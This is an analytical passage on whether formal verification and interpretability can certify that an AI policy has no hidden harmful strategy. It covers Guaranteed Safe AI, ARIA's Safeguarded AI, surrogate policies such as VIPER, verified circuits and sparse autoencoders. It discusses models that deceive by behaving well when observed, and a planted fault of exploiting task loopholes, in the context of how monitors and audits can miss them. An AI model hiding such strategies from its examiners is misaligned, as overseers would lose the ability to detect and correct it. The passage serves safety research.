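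Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee holds even if the AI system remains uninterpretable, although they want people to be able to understand the world model. They also mention an alternative, which is to extract an interpretable policy from a network and prove things about it. They suspect that this would often be harder, because a policy may be more complex than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They say that which approach is easier in a given field is an empirical question.

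### The world model and the world

Much of the criticism concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or the effects of a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the total risk to software. By that estimate, about 80% of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

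Dickson thinks the AI threats people worry about most are the hardest to model. He says that predicting exactly what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the state of the body at the start. Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

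A commenter on Dickson's essay calls its objection uncharitable, because the proposal was to check narrower questions. But Dalrymple and colleagues propose both narrow and broad checks. Their narrow example is DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would be a modest achievement and is probably feasible. They also describe a system that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set bound, and Dickson's objection is a serious one against this broader check. The narrow check is easier because someone has already listed the pathogens, so it doesn't protect against unlisted ones.

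Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. They also say that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If someone proves that a policy is safe for n steps according to the model, one should believe that it will be safe in reality with probability at least

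(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this comes to 99% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 10,000 steps, or less than three hours for a policy that acts once a second. The actual probability may be much higher, because many errors in a model are harmless. Estimating ε is the harder problem. Someone who has watched the lamp for a year can estimate how often it comes on, but nobody can estimate the error due to a second lamp that isn't in the model. The policy may also bring about unfamiliar states, as Shah and colleagues' agent did when it destroyed all the monsters, and the model is likely to be least accurate in those states.

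Recent work on learned world models doesn't remove this difficulty. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that computers can analyse formally, and cites research in which the error of the learned simplification can be measured. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because mistakes in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions. A learned model of the cart could predict every state in the training data perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when the lamp is on.

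Another way to handle uncertainty is to make the model deliberately broad. Where people are hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things they might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The lamp that can change at any step is a model of this kind. It covers a short circuit, a saboteur and every possible pattern of switching, including the one that keeps the cart shuttling between cells 3 and 4. If the set is too broad, however, nothing useful can be proved. People might do almost anything in response to advice, so a model that allows for everything will include a harmful response to nearly any advice. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, asks how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology. That seems to be the right question, and it is a bigger problem for assistants than for vehicles,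 because the people in and around a vehicle have few possible actions in the next two seconds.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system during use and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations contradict the model. The guarantee holds only if the world behaves as modelled, and a monitor can check part of that condition. If the proof for the cart assumes that the lamp is off, a monitor can stop the cart as soon as the lamp comes on, provided that the cart has a sensor for the lamp and that stopping is safe. Another commenter on the defence approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless if one believed there was a guarantee, which overlooks that the guarantee is conditional.

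### Writing the specification and checking the proof

Specifications have problems even when the world model is good. When a concept such as harm is hard to define, people often substitute something easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. They argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They also expect AI systems to help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree. Such cases could well reveal a harm that the human authors had missed, but failing to find more of them doesn't show that none remain.

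Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors, gave a different answer in the discussion of Dickson's essay. He argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems so that verification is possible. He is concerned with infrastructure such as hardware and cryptography, for which one can specify what an attacker must not achieve. This is a reasonable answer, but the proof is then about the infrastructure rather than the AI system. A proof that no attacker can extract a cryptographic key covers attacks that nobody has imagined, including those by an AI system, but it doesn't show what else that system might do. Another participant in the discussion objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure.

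Progress in AI is most likely to help with the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees currently take a lot of specialised labour, even for fairly simple software, but they expect AI systems to do much of it. The system that finds a proof need not be trustworthy, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the result. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proving theorems, but doubts that it will help in time with models and specifications. He also objects that a buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to establish that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Users of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers can't inspect the machine at all.

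Dickson also says the proposal's supporters hope for failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objected that this is inaccurate, since the specification may itself allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition supports him. The correction makes the goal more modest, but bounding the probability of harm requires defining harm just as much as proving that harm never happens.

### The programme in 2026

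When the proposal appeared in May 2024, Dalrymple was already leading Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

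*Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026 (Ammann, 2026), reports that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and verification. Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and now concentrates on cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The programme ends in late 2027.

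ARIA's stated reasons for these decisions concern the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, so the decisions don't show that the original plan was technically impossible. They move the work to an area where specifications and models are easier to write. Ammann cites as a precedent an earlier American programme whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The new plan will mainly produce proofs about software and other things that AI systems make, but a proof that a firewall is correct doesn't show what other strategies the AI that wrote it may contain.

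Ammann expects that as machines take over the proving, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore also funding tools to help people examine these by pointing out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. For the cart, such a tool would have to prompt someone to ask whether there is a second lamp.

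## Faithfulness: whether the explanation matches the policy

The first premise of the argument for a certificate is that the explanation agrees with the policy, to a stated tolerance, on a stated set of inputs. If it doesn't, a reader could search the explanation thoroughly, correctly conclude that it contains nothing harmful, and still be wrong about the policy. The same explanation can look very faithful or not faithful at all depending on the choice of inputs, the method of counting disagreements and the size of the tolerance.

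### Measures of agreement

The most common measure of faithfulness is the share of visited states in which the explanation gives the policy's action. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, points out that this share depends on how researchers collect the states. They can run the original policy, run the surrogate, or pick situations that interest them, and each choice generally gives a different figure.

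Suppose the cart's lamp is on throughout one run in ten, and the surrogate is "always go right". In ten runs, the lamp-sensitive policy makes 57 moves, six in each of the nine lamp-off runs and three in the lamp-on run, which ends at cell 0. The surrogate is wrong only about those last three, so it agrees with the policy on about 95% of moves. If the surrogate drives the cart instead, it makes 60 moves, six of them with the lamp on, and the agreement is 90%. If all 20 states count equally, the agreement is 50%. All three figures are correct, but a reader told only "95% faithful" can't tell that the other 5% is a complete run to cell 0.

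Breaking the figure down by action makes it more informative. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extract logical rules from an agent's behaviour and use an "activation rate" to measure how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. For the cart, a similar breakdown would show that the surrogate predicts every move to the right but misses every move to the left. But if the lamp was off in every recorded run, the breakdown would show no errors.

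A stricter measure requires the outputs of the explanation and the policy to differ by no more than the tolerance for every input in a stated set, so a single counterexample refutes the claim. A certificate needs this kind of agreement. If a surrogate chooses the same action as the policy in every state of a region, anything proved about the surrogate's runs inside that region also holds for the policy's runs there.

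One can also compare whole trajectories, where small disagreements add up. Suppose the surrogate and the policy disagree on 0.1% of steps, independently at each step. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a disagreement rate of about one step in 100,000.

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. An average of 0.1% might mean one disagreement in every run of 1,000 steps, or it might mean that the surrogate matches the policy throughout 999 runs and disagrees at every step of the thousandth. An unknown strategy that is active only under a rare condition could easily produce the second pattern. An examiner should therefore check how the disagreements are distributed as well as how many there are.

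When the surrogate takes a different action from the network, it also changes the next state, so the two policies can drift into separate parts of the state space. This is called covariate shift. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which turns trained networks into lists of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, found that the harm depends on the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving base, a list of nine rules agreed with the network on about 90% of held-out states but scored only about 210, against the network's 490, because its small errors accumulated until the pole fell. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the system tends to correct such errors by itself, and a list of about 12 rules scored almost as well as the network.

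The results for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, are the most worrying for anyone who relies on average agreement. As Garrido-Merchán allowed finer distinctions in the rules, they agreed more often with the network on states the network itself visited. Yet when the rules were derived only from those states, the lander crashed almost every time, at every level of detail.

### VIPER and proofs about surrogates

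VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), reduces this drift by training the surrogate on the states that its own mistakes lead to. The surrogate is a decision tree, and the procedure works as follows:

1. Run the trained network, record the states it visits and the actions it chooses, and fit a tree to them.
2. Let the tree act, and record the states it visits.
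3. Look up what the network would do in each of those states, add these examples to the data, and fit a new tree.
4. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.
5. Use a verification tool to check the finished tree against a specification.

When VIPER fits a tree, it also gives more weight to states in which a wrong action is costly. The weight, in the form that Garrido-Merchán gives, is

V(s) − min Q(s, a), taken over the actions a.

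V(s) is the expected return if the network acts as usual from state s, and the second term is the expected return if it first takes the worst available action. HIGHLIGHTS uses nearly the same quantity to choose its clips. For the cart with the lamp off and γ at 0.9, the weight is about 1.48 in cell 1, where a wrong move ends the run in cell 0, and 0.19 in cell 8, where a wrong move only delays the cart by two steps. If both states are in the data, VIPER therefore weights cell 1 almost eight times as heavily as cell 8.

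This weighting makes sense for a tree meant to score well, but it measures a mistake by the reward lost. A harm that the reward doesn't reflect adds nothing to a state's weight, so the tree may well be inaccurate about behaviour that an examiner would care about a great deal.

Trees are much easier to verify than networks because each path through a tree ends in one action and covers a region of inputs with simple boundaries. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another balances a pole stably. They also proved that a third, which plays a version of Atari Pong, is robust to small changes in its input, but all three proofs apply only to the trees, not to the networks.

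Proofs about a tree don't automatically carry over to the network it imitates. "Always go right" is a very small tree, and it is easy to prove that a cart following it from cell 3 never enters cell 0, whether the lamp is on or off. The proof is valid, but the lamp-sensitive policy still drives into cell 0 when the lamp is on. Bewley reads the VIPER paper as using trees to prove properties of the original networks, and calls this debatable if the states in a tree's training data aren't representative of those the network encounters.

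To transfer a proof from the tree to the network, one would have to show that both choose the same action in every state that matters. Showing this requires a verifier that can handle the network, and such a verifier could often check the safety property on the network directly. The tree would then mainly help people decide what to check.

Surrogates for policies that take images as input can also rely on features whose meaning is unknown. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds decision trees for agents that play Atari games. A neural network first compresses each set of four game images into 16 numbers, which the tree then tests. One tree for Ms. Pac-Man first tests whether feature 12 is at most about 14,173. A reader can follow this test but can't tell what feature 12 represents, because the neural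 network remains unexplained.

The trees for this game are also fit to very few examples. Qian and colleagues group states by how the 16 features contribute to the agent's choice, with one group for each of the nine actions, and locate a boundary point between each pair of groups, for a total of 36 points. They convert each point back into feature values, run the original policy on those values to get its action, and fit the tree to the results. Using the policy's own actions guarantees correct labels at those 36 points, but it doesn't show whether the tree matches the policy anywhere else.

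### Certificates for lost performance

Some surrogates have a mathematical limit on how much return they lose. Garrido-Merchán derives one and tests it in a grid game where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The game has 16,944 reachable states, few enough for a computer to look up the network's preferred action in each. An algorithm then builds an ordered list of rules, in which the first rule that applies determines the action. One list begins roughly like this: if there is a path to the goal, follow it; otherwise, if standing on the key, pick it up; otherwise, walk towards the key.

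Write J(N) for the network's expected return, when it always takes its preferred action, and J(L) for the rule list's. The difference between them is exactly

J(N) − J(L) = [1 / (1 − γ)] × Σ d(s) A(s), summed over all states s.

Here d(s) is the share of time the network spends in state s, with earlier steps counting for more. A(s) is the advantage of the network's action, which is the extra return from taking that action once and then following the list, compared with following the list throughout. If the network and the list agree in a state, A(s) is zero and the state contributes nothing to the sum.

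In the remaining states, the advantage can be at most 2R / (1 − γ), where R is the size of the largest reward or penalty in a single step. If ε is the share of the network's time that it spends in states where the two disagree, it follows that

J(N) − J(L) ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)².

In this game, R and γ are both 0.99, so the right-hand side is 19,800 times ε. For fully trained networks, ε was about 5%, which gives a limit of roughly 990. Returns in the game can only lie between −1 and about 0.81, which already keeps the gap below 2, so the limit is valid but useless.

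Garrido-Merchán therefore offers a second certificate, which uses the actual size of the advantage in each state instead of the largest possible one. For fully trained networks, it is tighter than the first by a median factor of about 13,700. It was typically 0.073, the same as the actual gap, which was in the rule list's favour. For networks whose training had stopped early, the second certificate was typically 0.739 for the initial rule lists, about twice the actual gap of 0.366.

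Both certificates require knowing how the environment responds to every action, what the rewards are, where runs begin, and which states can be reached. With the same information, a computer can calculate both returns exactly, as it did in this study. The second certificate is therefore mainly useful for identifying the states where the difference in return arises.

These certificates also provide little evidence about unknown strategies, because they weight each state by the time the network spends there. Garrido-Merchán describes rarely visited states as a blind spot. If the lamp is always off in the model of the cart, "always go right" has an ε of zero, and either certificate correctly puts the loss of return at zero, whether or not the network has the lamp strategy.

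The rules can also describe a different policy from the one the network follows. The networks in the study assign a probability to each action, and the rules imitate only the most probable one. In the networks whose training had stopped early, always taking the most probable action scored about 0.47 lower than choosing actions at random according to their probabilities. A rule list that copied the most probable action perfectly would therefore have described a much worse player than the network choosing at random.

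### Agreement outside the training data

A simplified description can match a network closely on familiar inputs but diverge from it on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the networks' internal representations. The simplified versions followed the originals more closely on data like the training data than on systematically different data. On the different data, they sometimes failed where the originals succeeded and sometimes did better.

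More recent evidence from reinforcement learning shows that a lot can depend on the terms an explanation uses. Garrido-Merchán trained networks on another key-and-door game, played on an 8-by-8 grid, and built several surrogates from their behaviour on that grid, including decision trees and Prolog rules. Some trees used absolute positions, such as whether the agent's column is at least 5, while other trees and the Prolog rules used relations, such as whether the agent is facing the key. The networks and all the surrogates then played on grids of other sizes without further training.

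| Player | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid (training) | 16 × 16 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| Trees using relations | 0.947–0.948 | 0.968–0.969 | 0.968–0.979 |
| Trees using positions | 0 | 0.505–0.612 | 0 |

A position tree would have predicted that the network would fail completely on a larger grid, but the network did very well. For a safety examiner, it is worse to predict success where the policy fails. Bewley notes that a surrogate that generalises better than the policy is a problem for someone trying to understand the policy, because it may hide the policy's weaknesses. "Always go right" is such a surrogate, since it copes with the lamp and the policy doesn't.

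The Prolog rules agreed with the network on about 91% of held-out states from the training grid, compared with about 99% for the relational trees, but they scored about as well as the trees on every grid. Garrido-Merchán concludes that agreement on the training data is the wrong measure for this task. That is reasonable if the aim is a surrogate that plays well on grids of any size, but a similar score doesn't show that the rules describe the network's behaviour, because two policies can earn the same return in different ways. On the 16 by 16 grid, the rules scored slightly higher than the network, so the network must do something there that the rules leave out.

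### Circuits with proofs

To test a circuit, researchers keep its components active and replace the output of every other component with a fixed value, often zero, a step they call patching. They regard the circuit as faithful if the network still gives nearly the same output. They usually check this on a finite number of inputs, and a slightly different input might give a different result. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that a circuit matches its network throughout a region of inputs.

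Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a program that can prove statements about a network's output for every input in a region. Such a program normally examines one network at a time, but faithfulness is a relation between two. They therefore combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input, and the combined network returns both outputs side by side. The verifier then looks for any input in the region that makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If it proves that there is none, the circuit has what they call input robustness:

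|network(z) − circuit(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within distance ε of a chosen image.

In this formula, ε limits how far each pixel may change, and δ is the tolerance for the output.

Their other requirement, patching robustness, concerns the values that replace the missing components. A circuit might match the network only because those values happen to be zero. To rule this out, Hadad and colleagues have the circuit process the chosen image while the components outside it take the values they have when the full network processes another input in the region. For every such input, the circuit's output must stay within the tolerance of the network's normal output for the chosen image.

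To find a circuit, their algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It makes a removal permanent only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the requirement. For comparison, they ran the same search using an ordinary test on three sample images instead of a proof, then checked the resulting circuits with the verifier. The table gives the averages for input robustness on four image-processing networks.

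| Network's task | Components | Circuit size, sampling | Robust, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Robust, proof | Search time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

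The search by sampling took less than a second on average for every network. The results for patching robustness were similar. Circuits found with fixed replacement values (zeros or averages) were robust in 33.3% to 63.3% of cases, and the proved circuits were again robust in 100%. The proofs took between about three minutes and an hour and a half per circuit.

The 100% figures are true by construction, since the algorithm keeps only what the verifier has proved. The interesting results are how often the other circuits failed and how little the proofs added to circuit size, which for input robustness was only about one to three components on average. Three images are a weak test, though, and sampling hundreds of inputs from the region might well have found more robust circuits. The comparison shows that agreement on a few points is poor evidence of agreement around them, but it doesn't show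 how well careful sampling would do.

The proofs also cover very little. The digit network has about 10,500 parameters, and each circuit applies to small neighbourhoods of three chosen images. In the main digit experiment, no pixel value could change by more than 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, none of the circuits found by sampling were robust, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.75 of the network's 31 neurons. Circuits that large are faithful but hardly simplify the network.

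The share of circuits that count as robust also depends on the criterion. In the main digit experiment, the circuit's score for the correct digit had to stay within 2 of the network's, and the scores for the other nine digits didn't count. By this criterion, 19.2% of the circuits found by sampling were robust. The share was 6% when all ten scores had to stay within 4 of the network's, and 73% when the correct digit only had to keep a set lead over the highest-scoring other digit. A claim that a circuit is faithful should therefore state the criterion as well as the region.

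Even if an explanation matches a network's output on every possible input, it does not establish how the network works. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that takes two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. One of its six components computes x₂ directly. Another computes x₁, and a third computes whether x₁ and x₂ differ. Either the first component alone or the other two together can reproduce the output exactly, so there are two perfectly faithful circuits with no component in common. This doesn't matter for a certificate about behaviour on the four possible input combinations, but it would matter to someone who wanted to use the circuit to predict what the network does on inputs outside the proof.

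The same toy network shows why removing components one at a time may leave a circuit larger than necessary. Suppose the search reaches a circuit made up of the component that computes x₂ and two identical components that compute x₁ and cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three changes the output, so the search stops, even though removing the identical pair together would not change it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit must satisfy both kinds of robustness at once, under certain conditions on the regions and on the values the components can take.

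Applying these methods to a policy would add a further problem, because a policy's inputs change as it acts. TaxiNet uses images of the runway to estimate quantities for steering an aircraft on the ground. The proof covers the network's output for three images and their close neighbours. When the aircraft moves, the camera takes a new image, which may lie outside all three neighbourhoods. A certificate for the whole journey would need a region that contains every image the camera might take on the way. The experiment with larger neighbourhoods suggests that faithful circuits for such a region might be almost as large as the network.

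### Using the explanation as the policy

One way to avoid the problem is to discard the network and deploy its surrogate. The explanation then matches the policy perfectly because it is the policy. For example, if a VIPER tree is deployed to play toy Pong, the proof that the tree never loses applies directly to the deployed policy.

Bewley argues that building an understandable agent and understanding an existing one are both worthwhile, but that researchers should not confuse them. Only return matters if the surrogate will replace the network, while only fidelity matters if the network will stay in use. The two aims can conflict. In an experiment with driving policies that Bewley describes, medium-sized decision trees avoided crashes about twice as well as the largest trees, even though the largest agreed with the original policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases.

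Replacing a network with a decision tree or rule list may reduce performance. Bewley cites a study in which a decision tree imitated a network that played a Mario game. As the tree grew, its average reward levelled off at about 30% below the network's, and doubling the tree's size did not improve it further. In Garrido-Merchán's experiments, the best rule lists for LunarLander scored 155 against the network's 221, even after training on the states that their own mistakes led to. But with enough rules, the lists matched the network in Acrobot and outscored it in the first key-and-door game. Replacement is therefore practical for some tasks, but each task has to be tested to find out.

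The size of the explanation can be a more serious problem. A list of simple threshold rules divides the space of observations into boxes, and if the policy's true boundary runs diagonally, the boxes can only approximate it in small steps. Garrido-Merchán proves that for such a boundary, halving the rate of disagreement can require twice as many divisions along each dimension. The number of boxes along the boundary then grows by a factor of about 2ᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of dimensions, which is 8 for the four measurements in CartPole and 128 for the eight in LunarLander. The actual lists grew more slowly than this worst case, but the most detailed ones for LunarLander still had about 300 rules. For a policy that reads tens of thousands of pixels, such a list is infeasible unless something first reduces the pixels to a few meaningful features.

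When a short surrogate performs well, people can repair it as well as read it. Garrido-Merchán gave Claude, a language model, three poorly performing rule lists from the first key-and-door game and asked it to find the faults. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent that arrived there without the key got stuck. It proposed four changes across the three lists. An exact calculation of the return confirmed that each change was an improvement, and all three lists then reached the best possible score. The trial was small, but the rules made the fault visible, as an explanation should.

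A surrogate still needs examining before it replaces the network, because it may have copied a harmful strategy from the network or acquired new ones. For instance, each of the Prolog lists ends with a default action for states that no other rule covers, and an examiner would have to work out what happens if the agent keeps repeating that action.

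## Exhaustiveness: whether anything has been left out

The second premise of the argument for a certificate is that the explanation accounts for everything the policy does on the stated inputs. Surrogate policies meet this premise almost automatically because they give an action for every state, so their mistakes are failures of faithfulness, not coverage. Explanations built from a network's internal parts are more likely to be incomplete, because researchers identify the parts one at a time and can describe each one correctly but still miss one that matters.

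### Listing every feature

Some early image-recognition networks contained neurons that each responded to one recognisable thing. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a car detector that combined signals from wheel detectors with other visual clues. If all neurons were like this, examiners could go through them one by one. But Anthropic found that most neurons in the language models it studied responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

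*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an article by Anthropic researchers in the company's online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, attributes the jumble to superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the lamp is on". A network in superposition represents each feature with its own combination of neurons. Each neuron takes part in several features, so the network can represent more features than it has neurons. In one experiment, a small network had 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers. An exact calculation takes two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 numbers. When most of the numbers were zero most of the time, the network represented more than 40 of them, with some interference between them.

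The article proposes that a complete list of features would let researchers make claims about what a network never does. A list of neurons would be enough if there were no superposition, but superposition means researchers first have to find the right combinations of neurons. With a complete list, they could check for dangers that nobody had thought of, because the list would "fully cover network behavior, in a sense".

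The same article qualifies this hope. Showing that a network has no feature for deception would not be enough. A capable network would probably have one anyway, since it has to represent deception to understand a novel or a fraud case. A more useful claim would be that no deception feature plays a part in certain circuits, such as those that determine the network's actions.

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal activity:

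1. Researchers record the activations, which are the outputs of a group of neurons, while the original network processes many inputs.
2. The autoencoder turns each record into a long list of numbers, one for each candidate feature, and nearly all of them are zero.
3. It then multiplies each number by a fixed pattern of activations belonging to that feature, and adds up the results to rebuild the record.
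4. Training adjusts the autoencoder so that the rebuilt records come close to the originals while few numbers on each list differ from zero.

For one record h, the result is

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + e.

Here dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the features don't account for. Another AI system, or less often a person, then labels each feature by looking at inputs that activate it.

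### What the error can hide

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the missing part is unimportant. Suppose a policy has two internal activations, 100 and 1, and goes right if the second is positive and left if it is negative. An autoencoder that rebuilds them as 100 and 0 preserves 99.99% of their squared size, the usual measure of reconstruction quality, but loses the only activation that determines the action.

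Rare features are especially easy to lose. Suppose that 50 features are active at any moment, each contributing equally and separately to the total squared size of the activations, and that one more feature of the same size is active on one input in a million. Leaving out the rare feature adds an average squared error of only one 50-millionth of that total. Language models have many features this rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* mentions that such models know about several of its authors, whose names presumably make up far less than a millionth of the training text.

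The error can even be zero on all the recorded data. If researchers record the cart's network only while the lamp is off, an autoencoder may rebuild every record perfectly without a feature for the lamp. Its list of features would be complete for those recordings but would lack the one behind the run to cell 0. The article therefore says that claims about safety need explanations that hold for the full range of inputs and beyond it.

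Labels can also be incomplete. In the article's small networks, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for a few others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would see the main feature nearly every time and miss the others. This result is about neurons, but an autoencoder's features could have the same problem, and a label based on the clearest examples wouldn't reveal it.

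Nobody knows how many features a real network contains, so researchers can't easily calculate how complete their list is. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized language model, and says that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By that guess, the list was at most about 3% complete. Because some features affect behaviour far more than others, this percentage doesn't measure the share of behaviour explained.

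There may also be no complete list of features to find. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* accepts that weaker claims about features are probably true but argues that the strong versions are probably not. It points out that the plan to list all the features and check whether each is safe depends on a strong version. If some of a network's computation doesn't consist of features, a longer list will not cover it.

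### Harmless parts in harmful combinations

Even if examiners had a complete list and judged every item on it harmless, the items could still cause harm in combination. One part of the cart's network detects the lamp, and another sends the cart left. A lamp detector does no damage by itself, and going left would be sensible if the goal were on that side, but the connection between them causes harm.

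ARC's June 2026 article on its research gives an example of an extremely bad approach to ruling out deception, which is to check a network one neuron at a time on the grounds that a single neuron can't be deceptive. According to the article, deception depends on how the components interact. The article calls for breaking the network into parts that are simple and also can't "conspire", which it interprets as a requirement that the parts be independent of each other. Neurons fail this requirement because their behaviour is correlated.

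Checking every combination directly would take an enormous amount of work, because thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs and about ten million times as many groups of three. The features in most of these groups probably never interact in any important way, so examiners could skip those groups if they could reliably identify them. Tracing circuits is one way to do this. For example, when a language model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic's researchers could follow the activity from a "Dallas" feature to "Texas" and then to "Austin". But Amodei wrote in 2025 that the researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected there to be millions. He also acknowledged that knowing every concept and circuit would not settle how to use that knowledge to reduce risks.

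### How much understanding would be enough

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, argued in May 2025 that such research is unlikely to provide highly reliable safeguards for very advanced AI. He had previously believed that it could. One of his reasons is that finding a circuit for deception is evidence that it exists, but researchers who don't find one may have missed it. He asked how they would know, and whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model.

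Explaining less than 100% of a policy doesn't rule out a harmful strategy without a separate argument about what the remainder can do. If a policy acts once a second and its examiners can explain 99.99% of its steps, about nine steps a day remain unexplained, and the cart's run to cell 0 takes only three. If the percentage measures parts of the network instead, the unexplained 0.01% could include the one connection that a harmful strategy depends on.

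One reader of Nanda's essay proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the 0.1% that might contain deception. This is a good reply. Like deploying a surrogate in place of the network, it would leave no unexplained part running. The reader hoped that the understood part would still be capable enough to automate research, including research into the rest of the model.

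Nanda answered that current methods don't provide the kind of understanding this would need. A rebuilt set of activations may carry more information than its labels describe, because the exact strength of each feature can matter. For example, the cart's "lamp" feature might have a strength of 1.03 in cell 3 and 1.04 in cell 4, and so also record the cart's position. Someone who kept the feature because they understood the lamp would unknowingly keep the position too. Examiners could test for this by rounding the strengths and checking whether the policy still works, but rounding might also reduce its performance.

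Nanda accepted that a stricter standard of understanding might remove this objection. He would still worry that 99.9% of a model includes a very large number of small rules of thumb, each sensible on its own, whose combined effects are unknown. But he mainly doubted that anyone could reach 99.9%. He was not very confident in his forecast, partly because he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He also thought interpretability research was worth continuing as one imperfect safeguard among several.

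### The case for a brain scan

Nanda's essay was partly a response to Amodei, who had argued for this research a little earlier. Amodei argued that behaviour is poor evidence about deception because a deceptive system would try to behave well under observation. He wanted a test, like a medical scan, that would be highly likely to detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's stated goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

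In one exercise, a team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of tools for looking inside the model, which shows that these tools can help people find a fault. But the teams knew there was a fault, so they could keep searching until they found it. Examiners certifying a model have to decide when to stop searching, even though the model may have no fault at all.

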